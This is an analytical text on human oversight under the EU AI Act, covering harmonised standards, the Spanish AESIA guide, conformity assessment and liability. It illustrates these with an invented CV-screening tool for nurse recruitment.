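The AI Act itself bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from a remote biometric identification system. Article 26(10) sets this rule for searches of recorded material, and Article 5 sets it for live use in public places. The ban partly fills the gap left by the exception to the two-person check, because an officer needs more than the match before acting against someone. It does not cover migration or asylum authorities that are not acting as law enforcement.

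### Does the overseer just take the blame?

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, shows how blame can be divided. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone, but Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking during tests, and the job required watching a car that usually drove itself.

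In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person can do. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They cite Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies allow agencies to adopt flawed systems and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

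They also see a legal incentive to add a person. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They add that the GDPR's rights to access and explanation apply only to solely automated decisions, so a company can avoid them by adding a person. This is partly wrong, because people can always request their own personal data. Only the right to information about a decision's logic depends on automation, and *SCHUFA* makes that right harder to avoid. Article 86 will apply even when a person took the final decision.

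The best answer to both charges is that the Act places the duties on organisations. A recruiter acting under the hospital's instructions is not a deployer, so the hospital cannot pass on its obligations by naming the recruiter as overseer. If it names someone without the authority or time to intervene, it breaches Article 26(2). Appointing an overseer in name only should therefore count as evidence against the employer. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which could help a recruiter who complains about an impossible workload.

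However, the Act does not protect the recruiter from being disciplined or sued. National employment and liability law govern that. A log showing that the recruiter spent eight seconds on each application might lead an authority to act against the hospital, or the hospital might use it to dismiss the recruiter for carelessness.

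## What do technical standards and official guides add to the legal text?

The AI Act sets no minimum time per application, though eight seconds is obviously too little. It also does not define "effectively" in Article 14 or "sufficiently" in Article 13. The EU leaves details like these to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. By late October 2026 they had finished only one for the AI Act, and it does not cover transparency or human oversight.

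### How a standard gets its legal effect

According to the European Commission, the EU began in 1985 to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. A law can require a lift to be safe and leave the thickness of its cables to a standard, which engineers can revise when materials improve. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as deliberately abstract, which makes them hard to apply until standards make them more prescriptive.

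Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. A standard normally goes through four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements to cover.
2. JTC 21 writes a draft, and outsiders can comment on it in a public enquiry.
3. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

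Only the fourth step creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard complies with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks a CV tool breaches Article 14 has to disprove compliance. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must itself show that its system can be overseen "effectively".

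The Commission reviews each standard against a checklist. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests should be reproducible, and the requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. These criteria suit lift cables better than human oversight, because two laboratories can load the same cable and get the same result, but whether a recruiter notices a wrong score depends on the recruiter, the workload and the time of day.

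### Two missed deadlines and one finished standard

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service.

The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. JTC 21 could not always adopt an international standard instead. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality-management rules because its purpose and concept of risk differed too much from the Act's.

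In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on a shortcut, which they called exceptional and temporary. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they can publish the standard without a final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from the enquiry will then be addressed only in the next version.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only finished standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That citation gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity, but only for how they organise their work. The maker of a CV tool who follows EN 18286 in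 full could still have to prove that recruiters can understand and overrule the tool.

The standards on logging and human oversight will arrive close to the date the rules apply, and may miss it. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, a year after its enquiry began. The draft on human oversight came out about ten weeks after that enquiry began. If it takes equally long, and the Commission again needs three months to cite it, providers will have the presumption of conformity from about mid-November 2027, roughly two weeks before the rules for recruitment tools start to apply on 2 December 2027.

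Redesigning a CV tool takes longer than three weeks, so providers will have to build to the draft standards, even though the final text may differ. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" to replace missing or deficient standards, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was instead considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### Logging and transparency in the draft EN 18229

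The draft standard closest to Articles 12 to 14 is EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". It now has separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but older documents describe a different division. In December 2025 the Spanish agency AESIA referred to a single part on all three subjects. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), still listed transparency and oversight together as Part 3. An earlier entry from ISS (2025) lists Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness, so the committee seems to have renumbered the parts. Readers of older guidance therefore need a part's title as well as its number to identify it.

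Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging and went out for comment in May 2026. The free sample contains the table of contents, the scope and some definitions, but not the requirements. Some headings group the events to log by much the same purposes as Article 12. Others cover how long to keep logs, how to protect them and how to reassess which events to log.

Only the section on remote biometric identification has a heading on the people involved in a review. Part 1 may therefore do little to close the "interaction-trace gap", where the log records that an application was rejected but not whether a recruiter looked at it. The section on the deployer's monitoring could still cover this.

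Anyone who claims to follow Part 1 must also follow at least some of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European standard connects it to the AI Act. As of June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft.

**Part 2, on transparency,** has the least public detail. The listing in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives only a general scope: terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems. It does not settle the main dispute about Article 13, which is whether a provider must explain individual outputs.

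The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 was still a draft when Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed it as a "transparency taxonomy" in its *Fiche technique Trustworthy AI*. A taxonomy can help a provider and a hospital use the same names for the same kinds of information, but it cannot determine how much information a recruiter needs to interpret a score such as 34.

### What the draft on human oversight covers

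DIN, the German standards body, published Part 3 as a draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The full text costs at least 105.20 euros, and only the table of contents is free (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The headings show which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires, so any account of how the measures would work is partly guesswork.

The draft's headings cover risk scenarios first, then a "reaction timeframe", and then the choice of measures. The timeframe is presumably how long a person has to act before harm occurs. If a hospital's CV tool holds each rejection email for 24 hours, a recruiter has a day to prevent a wrong rejection, while someone supervising a surgical robot may have a second or two to act.

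The draft has three categories of oversight measure. The examples here apply them to the CV tool:

| Category | Possible use in the CV tool | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A recruiter checks last week's rejections and reopens the wrong ones | The hospital may already have filled the post |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The tool holds an application and alerts a recruiter when it cannot read a diploma | Nobody looks at errors that trigger no alert |
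| Continuous monitoring | A recruiter watches the scores arrive and can pause the tool | Attention fades when little goes wrong |

With a 24-hour timeframe, a weekly review would come too late to stop a rejection, but an alert would work if someone read it the same day.

A retrospective review that only improves future decisions does not satisfy Article 14. If the final standard let a provider rely on such reviews alone, an authority would have good grounds to dispute the presumption of conformity. A review that comes early enough to reverse the individual decision is easier to defend.

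None of the three categories is prior approval of every output. The draft's separate section on biometric identification has a heading on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". This structure fits the reading that Article 14 contains no general requirement of prior approval, although the text under the headings could still treat an approval step as a form of monitoring.

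Another heading in the draft covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with a car's emergency brake. The draft might require limits set in advance, extra testing or a later review. It cannot simply excuse the provider, because the basic duty in Article 14(1) has no exception for technical infeasibility.

**Automation bias** has two headings, one on awareness and one on testing. Testing would go further than Article 14, which covers only awareness. It would also help with the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. An authority could ask for test results instead of trying to establish what an overseer was thinking. A provider might give twenty recruiters a set of applications with known scoring errors and count how many they catch. But the result would depend on who took part and how rushed they were, so it would be hard to meet the Commission's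 demand for reproducible tests.

The draft standard has a separate heading for each intervention function: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. It probably defines each function and lets the provider choose among them according to the risk. Requiring all four in every product would be stricter than Article 14, and a system that sends irreversible payments could not comply.

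Three further headings cover points that the Act leaves vague:

- **"Overload and conflict"** may deal with an overseer who receives forty alerts at once, or with two overseers who disagree.
- **"Limitations on residual risk"**, in the section on measures that deployers carry out, may cap the risk that a provider can pass on to its customers. A company could then no longer leave a known scoring fault in place and tell the hospital to check harder.
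- **"Manual reviewer independence mechanisms"** could include hiding the first person's verdict on a biometric match from the second.

The biometric section also has a heading on reviewers' competence. This fits poorly with the Commission's rule that standards should concern products, though Article 14 requires these reviewers to be competent.

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, are preparing their own guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft that was open for comment until February 2026.

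### What the Spanish guide offers in the meantime

AESIA wrote its guide on human oversight as a stopgap until the harmonised standards are ready. Following it creates no presumption of conformity, but unlike the draft standard, it is free to read.

Several of AESIA's recommendations match headings in the draft standard. The "forced error" mode is one way to test for automation bias, and the continuity plan fits the heading on safe states. AESIA also wants systems to record pairs of proposed and chosen actions, which could be among the events that Part 1 requires providers to log.

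AESIA's guide and the draft standard differ most over human approval of outputs. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each output of a high-risk system, while the draft standard has no general category for this kind of approval. A provider that follows the Spanish guide might build a CV tool that sends nothing until a recruiter clicks "approve". One that follows the standard might send rejections automatically after a day and alert a recruiter only to the doubtful ones. The second design is cheaper to run, and once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, it would also benefit from the legal presumption of conformity, so AESIA would probably find it hard to insist on the first.

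AESIA planned to revise the guide as the standards progressed and after the adoption of the Digital Omnibus.

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

CEN and CENELEC decide largely in private how many hours a person has to stop a wrong rejection, or how much risk a provider may leave to its customers. These decisions are partly technical, but they also affect how much protection job applicants get. *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), states that all ongoing projects are confidential. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or whom they work for, when they use information from outside the official minutes.

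Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

The complaint relied on two Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards requested in that case. Neither judgment settles whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman acknowledged this in a letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

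The Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the duty to disclose EU law does not yet apply. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission's position is a reasonable reading of the judgments, but it gives people a right to see the rules only when it is too late to influence them.

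The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the figure is a headcount and doesn't measure how many hours each expert can spend on drafting. The "independents" could also include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants identified. The Commission has no official figures and no access to the experts' affiliations beyond the national body that appointed them.

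Groups outside industry have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives ETUC an average of 366,000 euros a year and the consumer body ANEC 1.37 million, though this has to cover their work on standards of every kind. The Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part.

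The Commission's best argument is that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, largely accepted this. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, she found no maladministration and described the Commission's review as meaningful. But she urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and published that request two days later as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

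The Commission had also pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, as did CEN and CENELEC when they announced their shortcut. But if the two bodies publish the oversight standard without a final vote, a trade union's objection to, say, the reaction timeframe would not change the version the Commission cites. The German enquiry on the draft standard closed seven weeks before the Ombudsman published her request.

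## How is compliance assessed, before and after a system is sold?

Until CEN and CENELEC finish their standard on human oversight, a provider has to make its own case that people can oversee its system. Under the AI Act, the provider must manage and test the risks, record the results in a technical file, and run this work under a quality management system. The provider or an outside body then checks the system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Authorities can check the system again once it is on the market.

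### Risks and tests

Under Article 9, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse. It then has to reduce them in a set order:

1. Remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate.
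3. Give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

Human oversight belongs mainly to the second step.

The risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who judges this or on what scale, so the provider decides first and an authority may disagree later. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider might argue that an understaffed personnel office is the hospital's responsibility, but the provider's software could still limit how many rejections one person can approve in an hour.

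The provider must test the system before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. Setting the thresholds in advance stops a company from lowering them after a bad result. The tests must also ensure that the system meets all the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. A provider that measures accuracy but never tests oversight has therefore arguably done only part of what Article 9 requires. But the Act prescribes no method for testing oversight, and a provider could try to satisfy the requirement by checking only that the stop button works.

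### The technical file and the quality system

Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets an authority assess whether the system complies. The provider must write this documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The provider must also retain it for ten years after the system goes on the market, but does not have to publish it.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, and two entries matter most for human oversight. The first is an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret its output. The second covers the testing procedures, data and metrics, along with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Because Annex IV requires an assessment of the oversight measures, a list of buttons and screens should not be enough. Smaller companies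 can give the same information on a simplified form that the Commission must provide.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures that cover, among other things, how the company controls the design, how often it tests, how it handles modifications and which managers are responsible. A company that does not fully apply the harmonised standards must explain how else it will meet the requirements. The effort can be proportionate to the company's size. Good procedures make mistakes less likely, but a well-run company can still sell a tool whose screen recruiters misread.

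### A CV tool goes through the chain

Suppose a company plans to sell the nurse-ranking tool from earlier sections in December 2027. All the figures here are invented.

The risk is that the tool overlooks the licence in a foreign diploma and rejects a qualified nurse. In early tests, it underrated 30% of qualified applicants with foreign diplomas and 9% of those with domestic ones. Better training data cut the rate for foreign diplomas to 21%, and the company found no further technical fix.

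The oversight measure is a 24-hour hold on every rejection, during which a recruiter can reopen the case. The transparency measure is a short reason beside each score, such as "no nursing licence found", with a link to the pages the software searched.

**The test** uses 20 recruiters from hospitals that have no connection with the company. Each reviews 60 rejections in two hours, and ten of the 60 are wrong. The company sets two pass marks beforehand:

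- The recruiters must reopen more than 80% of the wrong rejections, and the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 80%.
- They must reopen no more than 10% of the correct rejections, so that they cannot pass by reopening everything.

The recruiters reopen 172 of the 200 wrong rejections, or 86%, and 70 of the 1,000 correct ones, or 7%. The company calculates a confidence interval of 81% to 91% for the 86% figure and records a pass.

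**The entry in the technical file** might read:

> Risk 7 is the rejection of qualified nurses with foreign diplomas. The measures against it are a 24-hour hold and a display of the reason and source pages beside each score. In Test 12, recruiters reopened 86% of wrong rejections (the pass mark was above 80%) and 7% of correct ones (the limit was 10%). The remaining risk is acceptable. The head of product safety signed this entry on 6 September 2027.

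This is useful evidence, but an assessor could still dispute it on several grounds.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow because the company treated the 200 decisions as independent. Each recruiter made ten of them, and a careless recruiter will miss several. If this doubles the variance, the interval widens to between 79% and 93%, and the tool fails its test.

The test had no comparison group. Recruiters who saw only the scores might have caught just as many errors, so the test can't establish whether the reasons on the screen helped. The conditions were also favourable, because the recruiters had two minutes per case and probably guessed that there were errors to find. A recruiter with three hundred applications to review in one afternoon may be less careful.

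The hardest dispute would be over the word "acceptable". Suppose the tool rejects everyone it underrates, and recruiters catch 86% of these errors in both groups. About 2.9% of qualified applicants with foreign diplomas would still be wrongly rejected, compared with 1.3% of those with domestic diplomas. Oversight has made wrong rejections much rarer, but a qualified nurse with a foreign diploma is still 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one with a domestic diploma, the same ratio as before. The company has tested whether recruiters catch errors, but it has no evidence that the result is fair. An assessor could send the company back to the first step in Article 9 and ask for more work on the model.

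#### When another company supplies the model

The file is harder to write if the CV tool relies on another company's language model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that the model's supplier must give companies that build on the model some high-level information, but fuller training details go only to the AI Office and national authorities. The company that sells the CV tool is still responsible for the tool's compliance.

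The Act tries to close this gap by requiring a written agreement between the two companies. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but according to the paper, the Office has not yet published any.

The paper also suggests ways a provider can gather evidence from a closed model. The provider can submit CVs that differ only in, for example, the applicant's language background, or remove one item at a time from a CV and see how the score changes. The test with 20 recruiters doesn't require access to the model's inner workings either, so a supplier's secrecy doesn't justify omitting it.

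### Who checks the result before sale?

For the CV tool, the company itself does. Article 43 assigns systems to different routes:

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, education and credit | The provider, through internal control (Annex VI) |
| Biometrics, if the provider applies the harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
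| Biometrics, if there are no such standards or the provider applies them only in part | A notified body (Annex VII) |
| Regulated products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |

Under **internal control**, the provider checks its own compliance and does not need anyone's approval. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

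**A notified body** is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess a provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may see the training data and, as a last resort, the trained model. Its certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products, and the body audits the provider's quality system during that time. A competent notified body would probably have recalculated the CV tool's confidence interval.

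When a biometric system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

Under the rule for biometrics, a company that sells remote face recognition currently needs an outside assessment because there is no harmonised standard on human oversight yet. Once the full set of standards exists, the company can apply them and assess itself, so the new standards could reduce outside scrutiny of some of the most sensitive systems. The provider of the CV tool assesses itself whether or not it follows a standard.

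For medical devices and similar products, the AI requirements become part of the product's normal assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside review by following standards. The manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies that already work under these product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

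The Commission can extend notified-body review to recruitment and the other Annex III uses through a delegated act. It must first consider how well internal control reduces the risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### Declaration, marking and later changes

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. It adds the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark in the interface, and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database. The public can search this database, except for a closed section on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

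If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the CE marking. A hospital that sees no number on its CV tool can infer that the company assessed itself.

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a **substantial modification**, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The CV tool's provider announced in advance that quarterly retraining would move scores by up to three points, so an update within that range needs no new assessment. Offering the tool for promotion decisions would require one because it would alter the intended purpose.

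Changes to the interface can matter as much as changes to the model. If the company adds a button that approves all pending rejections at once, the scores stay the same, but recruiters may stop reading the reasons. The new button arguably affects compliance with Article 14, although a product team could easily treat it as a minor convenience.

A supplier's update to the underlying language model is harder to control. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes replacing such a model with a new version as a potential substantial modification. A careful provider would insist on a fixed version in its contract and rerun its tests before switching to a new one.

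### Do published assessment methods test whether oversight works?

An assessor can check that the CV tool has a "reopen" button by clicking it. To find out whether oversight works, the assessor has to see whether recruiters use the button when they should. Most published methods concentrate on checking that features like the button are present.

capAI, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to turn the Commission's proposal into an assessment procedure. It took a company through five stages of a system's life, from design to retirement. The results were an internal review, a summary for the planned EU database and an optional scorecard for customers. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates the final wording of Article 14.

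*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* divides the requirements into checks and labels each a "control" or a "test". A control examines procedures, documents or safeguards, while a test measures how the system behaves. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that a tamper-evident log exists. The paper's example is a Scania system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles. The entry on manual override records that engineers can overrule the software's decisions, but not whether they overrule the right ones.

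The same paper lists eight checks for transparency, two of which are tests. One verifies that the system gives understandable explanations of its outputs, and the other that heatmaps highlight the relevant parts of the input. Neither measures what people do with the explanations. This matters because Ud Din and colleagues' review found that heatmaps doctors could see and read often failed to improve their decisions.

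The question list in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* goes further. Researchers developed its 488 questions, grouped under 94 checklist items, with staff from an Italian bank. The transparency section includes questions about results, such as how the provider verifies that recruiters interpret the output correctly, whether it tests different amounts of information on them, and how recruiters learn that two candidates' scores are too close to separate.

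The list's 40 questions on Article 14 are more conventional. They cover which design choices reduce automation bias, how the stop procedure works, and what happens to applications that the tool processed before it malfunctioned. None covers what share of wrong outputs overseers catch. The list would still help a provider find gaps, but its developers have not yet tested it with users.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, offer an explanation for this emphasis on features and paperwork. They divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, and four raters sorted them by type:

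| Part of the Act | Requirements | Address an AI-specific risk | Prescribe a process | Prescribe documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 to 15 | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |
| Article 13 (transparency) | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Article 14 (human oversight) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

An assessor can check most of Article 13 by reading the instructions for use. Article 14 is mostly about actual risks, which are harder to check from documents. The exact numbers are less reliable than the contrast between the two articles, because all four raters worked at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements address an AI-specific risk.

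Schnitzer and colleagues also derived a list of 40 risk sources from the text, including automation bias, poor interfaces, overseers with too little knowledge, and missing stop functions. An inspection can reveal a missing stop function, but automation bias becomes visible only when people use the system. Providers can use the list to decide what to look for, but it contains no tests. Schnitzer and colleagues warn against using it as a compliance checklist, because Article 9 also covers risks that the Act does not name.

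A recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it is a useful test case for all four methods:

| Method | What it offers on human oversight | Would it expose this recruiter? |
|---|---|---|
| capAI | A structure for the company's own review | Only if the company decided to look |
| *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* | Seven controls | Perhaps, if someone analysed the audit trail |
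| *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* | 40 questions on design, training and intervention | Perhaps, if the provider answered with test results |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | A list of risks that includes automation bias | No |

A provider could use the risk list to find problems and the question list to organise the evidence. It would still have to design its own test with real users, as the CV company did.

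### What logs can prove about oversight

Tests before sale show what recruiters can do under test conditions. Logs could show what recruiters did at work, but only if the logs contain the right information.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines when a log can be used to answer a legal question, such as whether a human was able to intervene. Answering that question requires knowing whether someone had the authority and enough time to intervene before the decision took effect. An ordinary log contains neither fact. Protecting the log against tampering does not supply them, because it only proves that nobody has changed the incomplete record.

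Janssen proposes that the log also sort events into legally relevant categories, for example by marking an entry as a rejection that a recruiter could still reverse. Janssen would also have it record how events relate to each other, such as who held override rights at the time and how long the hold lasted. For the CV tool, an adequate entry might show that the hold began at 14:02 on Monday, that a recruiter with permission to reopen the case was on duty, and that this recruiter opened the CV for 95 seconds on Tuesday morning.

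The argument is conceptual. Janssen has planned an experiment in which experts try to answer such questions from three kinds of record, but has not reported any results. The argument is also most convincing when the log is the only evidence. An authority investigating the hospital could combine a basic log with staff rotas, a list of access rights and interviews. A better log would save work and leave less room for dispute, but the authority could still answer the question without one.

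Janssen acknowledges that even a complete log has limits. Someone may have falsified it, or the recruiter may have been incompetent. The log shows that the CV was open for 95 seconds, but not that anyone read it. Logs are therefore better at disproving oversight than at proving it. If they show that nobody had permission to reopen the case, oversight was impossible, even if the manual described it.

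Logs can also show how quickly people reacted to a problem. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests that a deployer record the time between the first warning and the suspension, to show that it suspended a risky system without undue delay.

### Monitoring and incident reports after sale

After a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment tools begin to apply.

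The CV tool's provider might track what share of rejections recruiters reopen. If it falls from 7% to 1%, the tool may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped checking its rejections. A second recruiter who checks a random sample of fifty rejections each week could help show which. The provider depends on the hospital for this data, and the hospital may not want to document its own staff's mistakes.

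A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
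| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits. In the standard case, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so.

If combined data from several hospitals suggest that the CV tool discriminates, the provider must investigate. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Retraining the model straight away could destroy evidence, so the provider should first save a copy of the old version and inform the authorities.

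### What authorities can do

Market surveillance authorities can demand full access to the documentation and the training and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. This restriction matters little for human oversight, because authorities could not tell from the code whether recruiters understand a score.

If the authority finds a breach, it gives the company no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market. It can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

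Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone's rights have been breached, they can ask that authority to organise tests of the system "through technical means". It is unclear from the Act whether these tests can include an experiment with recruiters. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, so a nurse whose job application was rejected could prompt an inquiry without having seen the documentation.

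The July 2026 amendments moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. If the company that develops a general-purpose model also sells the CV tool built on it, the AI Office supervises the tool. This rule has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some other areas. A start-up that builds on someone else's model usually stays under national supervision. The AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

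### Fines and compensation

A provider that breaches Article 13 or 14 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list of offences covers these two articles indirectly, by citing the provider's obligations under Article 16, the first of which is to meet all the high-risk requirements. The same maximum applies to breaches of Article 50 and to deployers that breach Article 26.

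The maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts for small and medium-sized companies and, since July 2026, for somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A CV-software firm with a turnover of 4 million euros could be fined at most 120,000 euros, while a group with a turnover of 2 billion could be fined up to 60 million. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover. Each member state decides how far it can fine public bodies, such as a public hospital that deploys a system.

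Fines do not compensate the people harmed. The main EU instrument for compensation is the revised **Product Liability Directive** of 2024, now that the proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the revised directive creates duties to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or its causal link to the damage, for instance where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

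The directive treats software as a product and covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Suppose an insulin pump proposes the wrong dose, the doctor does not notice, and the patient is injured. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant parts of its technical file, and could presume a defect if the manufacturer refused. The court could also presume a defect if the pump breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury. Article 14 might well count as such a requirement once it applies. If the pump was defective, the manufacturer could not reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error.

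The directive would not help the rejected nurse, because discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough for a claim under it. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. The files and logs might still be useful in such a claim if a court ordered their disclosure.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* also considers a private solution, in which the provider promises to pay its customer if the human fallback fails. A company with a real fallback can afford a larger promise than one without. But the sum has to exceed the loss, because customers cannot prove every failure:

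minimum promise = loss ÷ probability of proving the failure

If a failure costs the hospital 10,000 euros and it can prove only half of such failures, the promised sum must be at least 20,000 euros. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce sums that far exceed the actual loss. The paper's author, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted the legal argument on which the model depends. Even if a court enforced the promise, it would compensate the hospital, not the nurse.

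### Is self-assessment too weak?

The CV company chose which risk to test, how many recruiters to include, where to set the pass mark and how to calculate the interval, and it had a commercial interest in passing. No outsider has to read its file before the launch, and rejected applicants have no general right to see it, so the mistake in the confidence interval could go unnoticed for years.

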